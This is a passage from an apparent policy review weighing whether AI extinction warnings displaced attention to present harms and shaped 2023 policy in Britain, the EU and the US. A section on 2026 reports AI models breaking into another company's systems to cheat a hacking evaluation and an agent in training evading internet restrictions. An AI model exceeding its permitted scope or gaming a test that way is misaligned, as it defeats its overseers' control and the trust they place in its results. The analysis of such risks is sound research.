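Grants to AI ethics groups grew between 2021 and 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.1 million over two, which raised the yearly amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. Ford's yearly funding for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 under a 2021 grant to about $443,000 under an August 2023 grant. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years.

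These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not much else. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided before the pause letter came out. Ford was also already committed to AI ethics. In *Beware the Squirrel*, Harding worried about funders who become convinced that long-term AI risk matters most, which she thought "very seriously detracts from support" for more urgent work. Testing her claim would require tracking what individual donors stopped funding, because a billionaire who gives to extinction research but would never have given to DAIR takes no money away from it.

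Grunewald's most elaborate test used Google searches. It estimated how searches for a topic moved with searches about existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much each series normally varies:

| Search topic | Estimated effect of a one-unit rise in interest in existential risk | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
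| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |

Grunewald named copyright as the only present harm that might have lost attention, and discounted that result because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. But the estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative, and its 95 per cent interval, from −0.24 to −0.02, excludes zero. Searches for the phrase still rose sharply. Both results can be true because, as in the example of the invented newspapers, interest can grow and still end up lower than it would have been otherwise.

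None of these estimates deserves much weight. They are right only if nothing else affected searches, which Grunewald said was unrealistic. The release of GPT-4 that March, for example, could have increased searches on many topics. Several prominent critics, including Bender and Arvind Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster after the letters, but some people may have followed them because of the dispute.

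Readers who objected in the comments mostly disputed motives and definitions rather than the data. Ryan Carey suggested that some critics dismiss existential risk because a danger that could kill everyone equally doesn't fit a story about oppression. Another commenter replied that the same people want action on climate change and nuclear war. Ryan Greenblatt objected to the assumption that an AI takeover would kill everyone. None of these points makes the figures more or less reliable.

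### Newer evidence on laws and news

Grunewald's data end in 2023. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It examined 684 American federal documents on AI, including laws, bills and executive orders, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model had rated how thoroughly each document dealt with 24 kinds of risk. Security, reliability and failures of governance received more attention than socioeconomic and environmental risks. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it set out detailed measures.

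MIT ranks the same 24 risks across the larger archive from which these documents came, which holds about 1,000:

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Failures of governance | Risks from many AI systems interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
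| Loss of privacy | Centralisation of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Privacy is near the top of the agenda, as is transparency, which AI ethics researchers have demanded for years. If talk of extinction had pushed present harms aside, we would expect loss of control to be near the top and privacy near the bottom. Two of the researchers' other concerns, concentrated power and environmental damage, rank low, but so do some risks that mainly concern people who think about advanced AI, such as harm to AI systems themselves. Legislators seem to prefer problems that resemble ones they already regulate, such as data breaches, to less familiar ones, such as the centralisation of power.

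Neither ranking is a direct test. Both combine documents from before and after the 2023 letters, so they can't show whether coverage of any risk fell. Hung and colleagues counted proposals as well as enacted laws, and a bill that a senator introduces but doesn't pursue takes up very little legislative time. The archive also leaves out most general laws, such as those against discrimination at work, which provide much of the protection against present harms. A better test would compare how many hours committees spent on each risk before and after spring 2023.

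The news data have a similar limitation, since they can't show how much coverage present harms would have had without talk of extinction. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, privacy appeared in 13.6 per cent of the articles that reported harms, and discrimination and bias in 13.0 per cent, each nearly twice the figure for existential risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that journalists stress tangible harms to society more than academic papers do. So extinction hasn't crowded privacy and discrimination out of the news. They may have lost some coverage to it, but not much, because extinction itself got little.

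### A philosophical assessment

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to put the complaint into a form that philosophers could evaluate. Most of the seven are philosophers, and one, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
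- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

A further premise states that if talk of existential risk does all this, it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of extinction, and would also explain the growing worry about extinction. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it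 overlooked smaller, specialised systems.

They concluded that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but allowed that some distraction could occur. Someone worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning up training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that is useless.

The four effects fairly summarize what critics had written in newspapers and blogs, but they are mostly about the influence of companies and politicians, and they leave out the premises about scarce attention and copying. Swoboda and colleagues discussed the Noema essay in connection with a different argument, about humanity's chances to intervene before a superintelligence could do harm, so they never addressed the best account of how distraction would work. For evidence that attention to present harms had held up, they relied heavily on Grunewald, so their finding and Grunewald's shouldn't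 count as independent. The Californian veto also supports their case less than it seems to, because the legislature had already spent time passing the bill before Newsom vetoed it.

### What remains of the critics' case

The evidence is against the critics' claim about the public, but they could still have a case about places where the agenda really is fixed in size. Richards later told an interviewer that politicians remember only a few items from a long list of AI dangers, and that extinction is guaranteed to be one of them. It would take a place that might have gone to a warning against using biased models to decide on mortgages. This is plausible, but it assumes that politicians would otherwise have remembered the mortgage warning, when they might have remembered nothing about AI.

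Britain's summit comes closest to a real example of displacement, because a two-day meeting has time for only a limited number of sessions. Its organisers said they were leaving bias and misinformation to existing international processes and each country's own policies. Whether that was a sensible division of labour or an excuse depends on whether those processes did the work. To show displacement, critics would have to identify meetings, staff or grants that were lost to work on present harms.

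Critics of extinction talk could also drop the word "distraction" and argue about remedies. Richards and colleagues pointed out that limiting open releases of AI models and their training data might help stop a dangerous system from spreading, but could undermine efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. Undermining those efforts would be a loss even if present harms got much more attention.

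Even if it were proven that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, it wouldn't follow that safety advocates should keep quiet, because every cause takes some attention from others. Grunewald came to think the whole dispute unimportant, roughly because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent will accept some lost work on biased software to lower it, while someone who thinks the danger imaginary will object to losing any.

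## Is "speculative" a fair description of the long-term risks?

People who call extinction from AI "speculative" are usually also arguing that the subject should wait, even though the word sounds like a neutral remark about evidence. In Best's terms, the grounds are that evidence is lacking, the warrant is that governments should deal with established harms first, and the conclusion is that extinction belongs lower on the agenda. AI safety advocates make a competing claim when they call the same danger "existential", since hardly anyone thinks an existential threat can wait. Both sides also tend to demand more evidence from their opponents than from themselves.

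### Choosing which claims to doubt

In 1985 the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch noticed this habit in their own field. The followers of Spector and Kitsuse were supposed to study how people turn a condition into a problem without judging the condition itself. Woolgar and Pawluch argued that these researchers kept breaking this rule by treating some claims as social constructions and others as plain fact, depending on what their argument needed. They called this "ontological gerrymandering", combining ontology, the study of what exists, with gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral boundaries to favour one party.

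Puddephatt (2021), in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker*, re-examines two of the cases. Spector and Kitsuse had written that marijuana policy changed although the drug did not, which suggested that the policy changed because of people's claims about the drug. But "the drug did not change" is also a claim about the world, and Puddephatt thinks it was probably false, because growers made marijuana stronger. Another sociologist, Pfohl, argued that adults had long beaten children in much the same way, and that doctors turned this into the problem of "child abuse" in the 1950s. Puddephatt replies that the doctors also had new evidence, because X-rays had let radiologists show lasting injuries for the first time.

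Critics of the extinction warnings often explain them by pointing to their drama, their usefulness to companies or the ideology behind them, while treating present harms as given. Safety advocates often treat the extinction risk as given and look for reasons why other people doubt it. When Trippenbach and colleagues explained the poor showing of extinction messages by people's psychology, they assumed the public was wrong, but some people may have understood the argument and found it weak.

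Woolgar and Pawluch suspected that nobody can argue about society without treating something as fact. Best agreed in a chapter called "But Seriously, Folks", and Pawluch later conceded that perfect consistency isn't practical. Puddephatt concludes that sociologists should accept that they are claims-makers too. Writers on AI can still ask the same questions about every risk, whoever is worried about it.

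### Three meanings of "speculative"

People use the word for at least three separate complaints:

- **No precedent:** nothing like it has ever happened.
- **No agreed probability:** experts can't settle how likely it is.
- **No plausible mechanism:** nobody has explained how it could happen.

Here is how some of the risks fare. The entries are judgements, and some are open to argument.

| Risk | Precedent | Agreed probability | Plausible mechanism |
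|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a software error | Yes | Roughly, where police keep good records | Yes |
| Catastrophic cyberattack using AI | Smaller attacks only | No | Yes |
| Extreme concentration of power through AI | Only by other means, such as armies | No | Yes, though people dispute how far it could go |
| Human extinction after a loss of control | No | No | Disputed |
| Suffering in AI systems | None that anyone can confirm | No | Disputed, because scientists don't agree on what consciousness requires |

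Nobody has an agreed probability for concentration of power either, yet critics of extinction talk rarely call it speculative.

The lack of a precedent is a poor argument against the risk of extinction, since nobody would be around to report one. The record of capable AI agents is also very short. Suppose that such agents carried a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe every year. The chance of getting through three years without one would be

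0.8³ ≈ 0.51

A clean record of three years would therefore be unsurprising even if the danger were enormous.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Forecasters in a tournament put it at roughly 3 per cent for the whole century, Hubinger put it at more than three times that for a single decade, and some of the experts Soares described are close to certain of disaster. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's exact figure, but the danger still deserves attention, just as a doctor would order a biopsy of a lump without knowing whether its chance of being cancer was 3 or 30 per cent.

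The missing mechanism would be the most damaging complaint if it were true, because governments can't prepare for a danger that nobody can describe. The usual argument about loss of control does describe one, in four steps:

1. Companies build systems that outdo people at planning, persuasion, hacking and similar tasks.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals in ways that their developers didn't intend.
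3. The developers' safeguards fail to stop them.
4. The damage is so great that humanity never recovers.

Each step could turn out to be false, so the question is how well anyone has supported them.

### What 81 academic papers assumed

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for that support in academic journals and mostly didn't find it. In September 2024 they searched the research databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that linked AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

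Many of the papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tended to assume that machines would acquire these. One author expected AI to develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality". Many papers moved from today's AI to artificial general intelligence without defining the term. Calculations of probability were very common. One author gave a 5 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years, and assumed that it would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. Bareis and colleagues object that such numbers have an undeserved "aura of perceived objectivity".

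Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception. He argued that hardware and research were both yielding smaller gains, so physical limits would constrain the runaway growth that other authors predicted.

Bareis and colleagues concluded that these futures were closer to "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have", than to plausible dangers that policymakers must prioritise.

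Critics who call the long-term risks speculative are right about the probability estimates, because a probability without a derivation only reflects someone's confidence. Their objection about machine consciousness is also fair, but the argument about loss of control doesn't depend on consciousness. A chess program beats people without being aware of anything. Leonard Dung, a philosopher in the sample, describes dangerous systems by their abilities, such as planning and hacking, which testers can measure.

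The review has several limits, some of which Bareis and colleagues acknowledge. The two databases don't cover everything, and critics of the extinction argument seemed to publish elsewhere, as do many of its supporters. An earlier review had found that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the subject, so the 81 papers may not contain the best case for either side. Bareis and colleagues rarely give counts, so "a considerable proportion" could mean 20 papers or 60. Their search ended nearly two years before the incidents of summer 2026. Even if all 81 arguments were bad, the conclusion could still be true.

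Woolgar and Pawluch's criticism also applies to the review by Bareis and colleagues, who searched one literature for hidden assumptions but took the "current regulatory need to tackle AI harms" as given. They write that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved, but still advise policymakers to give present harms priority. They also say that ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance moved existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but in his own manifesto Andreessen uses "existential risk" as a name for the enemy.

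### What 272 experts expected by 2030

A Delphi study is meant to produce better estimates than one author can alone. Experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous reasons, and can then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, when they were also shown how everyone's answers were spread. 214 people completed all three rounds.

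The list contained 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

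These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
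| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

The order of the top five risks means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. Safety advocates talk most about dangerous capabilities and races between developers, while AI ethics researchers talk about concentrated power and polluted information. The experts put all of these near the top. They gave false information, which is already widespread, about a one in eight chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, so they evidently didn't sort risks into mild present ones and catastrophic future ones.

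Misaligned AI (step 2 of the argument about loss of control) ranked outside the top five. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 17 per cent, or 9 per cent with precautions. Assuming precautions, they gave higher chances to environmental harm (12 per cent) and to inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). When each expert chose three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent picked them.

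None of these figures is an estimate of extinction. A million deaths is one person in 8,000, and a $100 billion loss could happen without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used much higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. A five-year horizon also leaves out most of what people mean by long-term risk.

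The percentages are probably too high even for the catastrophes they do describe. Some experts nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 invitees whom the researchers could track completed the survey. People who worry about AI are more likely to spend time on such a study. Each expert was also rating their own speciality, and Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Misalignment, dangerous capabilities, centralised power and harm to AI systems have no historical frequencies to anchor an estimate, and the experts disagreed more about them than about risks that have a historical record, such as cybercrime.

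### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study first released in December 2025, found that disputes about AI's risks are mostly not about morals. If they were, more evidence wouldn't help much. The study analysed what guests said about these risks on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show, between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each argument into premises, and another model reconciled the results. The software labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. It then paired optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for where their reasoning split.

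On existential risk, 7,526 pairs of arguments reached conclusions that contradicted each other. Of the underlying disagreements, 40 per cent were about causal claims, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and only 11 per cent about values.

The disagreement between Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee that a system which rewrites itself will stay safe, and that humanity wouldn't get a second chance. LeCun's view is also speculative, because nobody has yet seen friendly AI systems contain a hostile one that is cleverer than people.

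Bareis and colleagues found unstated assumptions in the extinction literature, and such assumptions also appeared throughout the podcast. For 76 per cent of the conclusions, optimistic and pessimistic combined, the speaker left out at least one premise that the argument needed.

Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman's argument doesn't contradict the evidence that chatbots can reduce loneliness. He values human company more, so the two sides disagree about whether comfort from a machine is the same good as comfort from a person. But that part of the study was small, so the greater role of values could be due to chance.

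Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The sample is a larger weakness because it includes only people one interviewer invited. The comparison also covers only part of the dispute over which risks get attention. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether a disaster is likely, whereas safety advocates and AI ethics researchers often disagree about which problem should come first. Values can matter a great deal in that second disagreement. AlgorithmWatch, for example, objects to weighing people's rights against trillions of future lives.

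Koçak and colleagues argue that people can update their forecasts as evidence accumulates and that research can narrow disputes about causes. Neither happens easily. In an earlier project, opposing experts spent months working through their differences and also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, but their views barely converged.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

A forecast about AI systems getting past their developers' limits came true in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), the models included an unreleased one more capable than any OpenAI had put on sale, and OpenAI had weakened their usual safeguards for the test.

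Journalists framed the event in different ways. Claims Journal called it a mistake in its headline. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used the phrase "went rogue", which suggests that the model has a will of its own. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the models did it to cheat on the evaluation. Cheating fits the second step of the argument about loss of control, in which a system pursues its assigned goal in ways that nobody wanted.

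OpenAI later disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had found 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope of a hacking exercise, all inside simulated networks. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved models from another developer.

In September an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped training and testing its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that it was the second such pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

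"Speculative" no longer fairly describes the worry that developers can temporarily lose control of their AI systems. In 2023, it was still a forecast that these systems would slip past their developers' safeguards. By the autumn of 2026 this had happened, and there were real examples of both middle steps of the argument. The word still fits extinction, if it means that there is no precedent and no agreed probability.

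The incidents provide very little evidence about the last step, in which humanity never recovers. The July models were trying to do well on a test, and testers had asked them to hack something. Nobody reported any deaths, and Hugging Face survived. OpenAI could also halt its own training when it wanted to, which is mild evidence for LeCun's view that people can correct failures as they go. A system much more capable than these models might be harder to stop.

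How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how surprising they would have been if the danger were imaginary. Suppose a reader had put the chance of an eventual catastrophic loss of control at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. If she thinks such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for that catastrophe as in one that isn't, her odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5 per cent. A sceptic who expected badly secured software to cause break-ins anyway would consider the incidents equally likely in both worlds and stay at 5 per cent. The sceptic would find it much harder to explain a case in which the developers noticed what a system was doing, tried to shut it down, and couldn't.

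## Have the letters changed what governments work on?

Open letters, new models and incidents tend to come at around the same time, so a policy that follows a letter may have another cause. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The pause letter made the news on 29 March, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May, and the extinction statement came out on 30 May. Almost any government decision about AI that summer came within weeks of a famous warning, so timing alone does not show that the warnings influenced it.

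Some kinds of evidence make a letter's influence easier to believe:

- Officials cite the text and give it as a reason for acting. This is easy to find, but politicians also quote whatever supports a decision they have already made.
- A document changes between drafts. If officials leave out a risk before a letter and put it in afterwards, something in between changed their minds, though it needn't have been the letter.
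- Diaries and announcements give the dates of meetings. They can show that ministers took up a subject before a letter appeared, or that its signatories had other ways of reaching them.

### Britain between March and November 2023

Britain is the best place to look, because its government changed course within months and left a dated trail.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | The government publishes a white paper on regulating AI. The pause letter makes the news the same day. |
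| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement. |
| Early June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI while visiting Washington. |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the extinction statement and announces an AI Safety Institute. |
| 1–2 November | The AI Safety Summit meets at Bletchley Park. |

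The UK government's March white paper set out a "pro-innovation approach", which meant tolerating some risk and not intervening in every case. One box mentions existential risks from artificial general intelligence as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central unit would monitor. Officials must have written this before the pause letter became news, so the subject already had a small place in British policy. Researchers at CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, welcomed the mention and said they looked forward to advising the government on it.

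It is hard to give the extinction statement all the credit for the UK government's attention to existential risk, because Sunak discussed the subject with three AI executives in May, six days before they signed the statement. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The executives also agreed to work with a new taskforce on AI models that had £100 million of start-up funding. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

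The government's tone changed soon after the statement. On 31 May, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still called the government "keenly light touch". A week later, Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) also connected the summit with the statement and recalled policymakers "in a state of panic" that June. These writers inferred a cause from the order of events. Officials had probably started discussing a summit before the statement appeared, since a week or so is very little time to think of one and sound out the White House. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, instead attributed the delegates' action to rapid advances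 in the technology.

The best evidence for the statement's influence is Sunak's speech a week before the summit, published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He read out the whole sentence about extinction. He told people not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. But he said that because the warning came from so many leading AI developers, political leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

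Sunak cited the statement's signatories as his reason for acting. The Center for AI Safety had left out any policy request to get those people to sign. The statement may not have persuaded him of anything, since he had already heard the same warning from the same people in private, but it gave him a respectable sentence to quote in public.

Because the signatories had asked for nothing in particular, Sunak could also choose his own response. He announced the AI Safety Institute, which would test new models, because the only people then testing AI's safety were "the very organisations developing it". He proposed a panel of experts like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments. He did not propose a law, saying Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood.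 In the same speech he mentioned almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, about ten times what the taskforce had received.

Before the summit, Sunak pressed other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). He largely succeeded. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction, so the warning entered an international document in a weaker form than the letters' signatories had used.

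CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* credits the summit with bringing long-term risks to the front of the discussion about AI safety, but not everyone there accepted that emphasis. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?" Harris was trying to apply the word to a different kind of harm without weakening it.

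The summit achieved less in practice than its speeches suggested. Sunak said that AI companies would give governments early access to their models, but Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found few details. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, contrasted Britain's work abroad on future risks with its light-touch regulation at home, and warned that this regulation could weaken its influence if the United States and the EU agreed on stricter rules. When the government later responded to the consultation on its white paper, PoliticsHome reported that some members of parliament were still asking how ministers would deliver what had been agreed at the summit.

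### Crisis, and the questions nobody asked

In *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025), Sarah Cheung of the University of Edinburgh studied how a sense of crisis affected British AI policies already under way, using political science approaches that emphasise the role of ideas in government decisions. She found that policymakers came to see AI as a threat to the public interest of all humanity and changed their approach in response. Cheung thinks the ability to set agendas in this way is becoming a separate source of power in the digital era.

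In her account, the crisis starts with the release of powerful models in late 2022 and early 2023, which set off the talk of existential threats. The letters would then be one way the alarm reached ministers. That fits the dates better than the idea that one sentence changed British policy at the end of May. But a method designed to show the influence of ideas is less good at weighing them against other motives. Sunak also wanted Britain to be the natural home of AI regulation, as Sanchez-Graells noted, and a summit on AI safety served that ambition whether or not he feared extinction.

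A year earlier, in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), Cheung asked which public the government meant when it set up a body to keep AI safe in the public interest. If the danger is extinction, it threatens everyone, and officials don't need to consult any particular group. But some people gain and others lose if a publisher replaces its editors with software, or if people increasingly talk to machines instead of one another, so officials have to decide whose interests count.

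In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane (2024) looked beyond Britain to the first international initiatives specifically about generative AI, namely the G7's Hiroshima process, reports from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Bletchley summit. She compared how they framed the subject with the standards of Responsible Innovation, an approach to governing technology. Its supporters want society to share responsibility for steering a technology, the public to take an active part, and officials to consider an innovation's purpose as well as its risks.

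Ulnicane found several overlapping centres of decision-making, dominated by a few rich countries. Officials mostly treated AI as a matter of managing risks. In a shorter version, *Governance fix for generative AI?*, she adds that officials framed the public debate largely as a choice between existential and immediate risks, and expected the public to adapt to the technology without helping to shape it. She calls this a "governance fix", by analogy with the "technological fix", engineers' quick technical solution to a social problem.

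The argument about displacement was over which risks officials should discuss, and AI safety advocates and AI ethics researchers both got some of what they wanted. AlgorithmWatch's question about what kinds of AI people want at all got much less attention. Entman found a similar problem in the debate before the Gulf War, where negotiation was missing, since people are less likely to support a remedy that the frame leaves out.

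Ulnicane is asking a lot of a two-day safety meeting, and public consultation may belong elsewhere. Her study also can't show where the risk framing came from. The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process on 20 May 2023, ten days before the extinction statement. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues make a complaint that is harder to dismiss, that the officials behind these initiatives described a turning point in human history, then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes of conduct and "light-touch" safety institutes.

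### A quotation and a draft law in Brussels

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the same sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She said that "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" had warned of the risk of extinction. She then asked Parliament to adopt the EU's AI Act quickly and called for an international body on AI like the IPCC. Sunak proposed something similar six weeks later.

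CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* credited the statement and its signatories with commanding the attention of leaders around the world, and von der Leyen's speech is a good example. But the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. Von der Leyen could at most use the quotation to argue for passing the Act quickly.

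The drafts of the Act are more informative. The Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. National governments added some in December 2022, before either of the famous letters. The final Act of 2024 contains extra duties for models with "systemic risk". In the preamble, legislators mention "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is the safety advocates' central worry. They attribute the concern to "international approaches", so the G7 process and the Bletchley summit may have helped put it there.

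There is also direct evidence that the pause letter reached the people writing the law. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the Act published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist and did not support a pause, but they agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention, promised rules for it, and called for a global summit. ChatGPT was by then one of the best-known products in the world, so they might well have written such rules without the letter. Still, lawmakers citing a text while they draft a law is better evidence of influence than a leader quoting it in a speech about a law already drafted.

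Europe's other big legal change owes even less to the letters. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first international treaty on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain helped to negotiate it, and its Alan Turing Institute had worked with the Council since 2020 on assessing AI's impact, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). As Kingdon would have expected, most of the texts that became law were ones specialists had started years before.

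### What senators heard

A US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from these hearings. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, grouped passages of testimony into themes, and looked for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses expressed and senators repeated.

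Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry and puts industry representatives at ten of sixteen. Her own appendix lists 21 witnesses and supports a weaker claim:

| Leach's classification | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Past or present industry ties, usually combined with academic or ethics work | 5 |
| Academia, with no industry tie listed | 4 |
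| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Industry witnesses were the largest group, and their share was highest at the start. Seven of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings had some tie to the industry, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the president of Microsoft. None of the 21 witnesses represented a trade union. The hearings also included critics. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", testified at the last one, and other hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes.

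Leach identifies three accounts of AI that prevailed. The first is that it will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the senators that his company's tools might "one day" help to cure cancer, but that the current ones couldn't. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Researchers' warnings lose their qualifications in much the same way when they become headlines.

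The second account is that AI is inevitable. William Dally, an Nvidia executive, said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The third is what Leach calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building the country's values into the technology and must stay ahead of China. Rijul Gupta, a chief executive, used this argument to caution senators against copying Chinese regulation, and a witness from IBM recommended "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI over regulation of the technology itself.

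Blumenthal briefly noted that "some of the experts have written that we should pause AI development" and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with very few law enforcers. Two of the pause letter's signatories, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were witnesses at the same hearing. The letter's subject was on the Senate's agenda, but its supporters had not persuaded the senator in charge, who knew they wanted a pause and rejected it as unrealistic.

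Leach goes too far in concluding that belief in inevitability kept senators from considering real limits on AI. Although Blumenthal had dismissed one remedy, he still supported another. In September 2023 he and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law that would have required developers of the most advanced models to register with an independent body and obtain a licence. Leach also doesn't count how often each account appeared, so readers must trust that her quotations are typical. Her premise that AI models only copy their training material has held up poorly, although her findings about what senators repeated don't depend on it.

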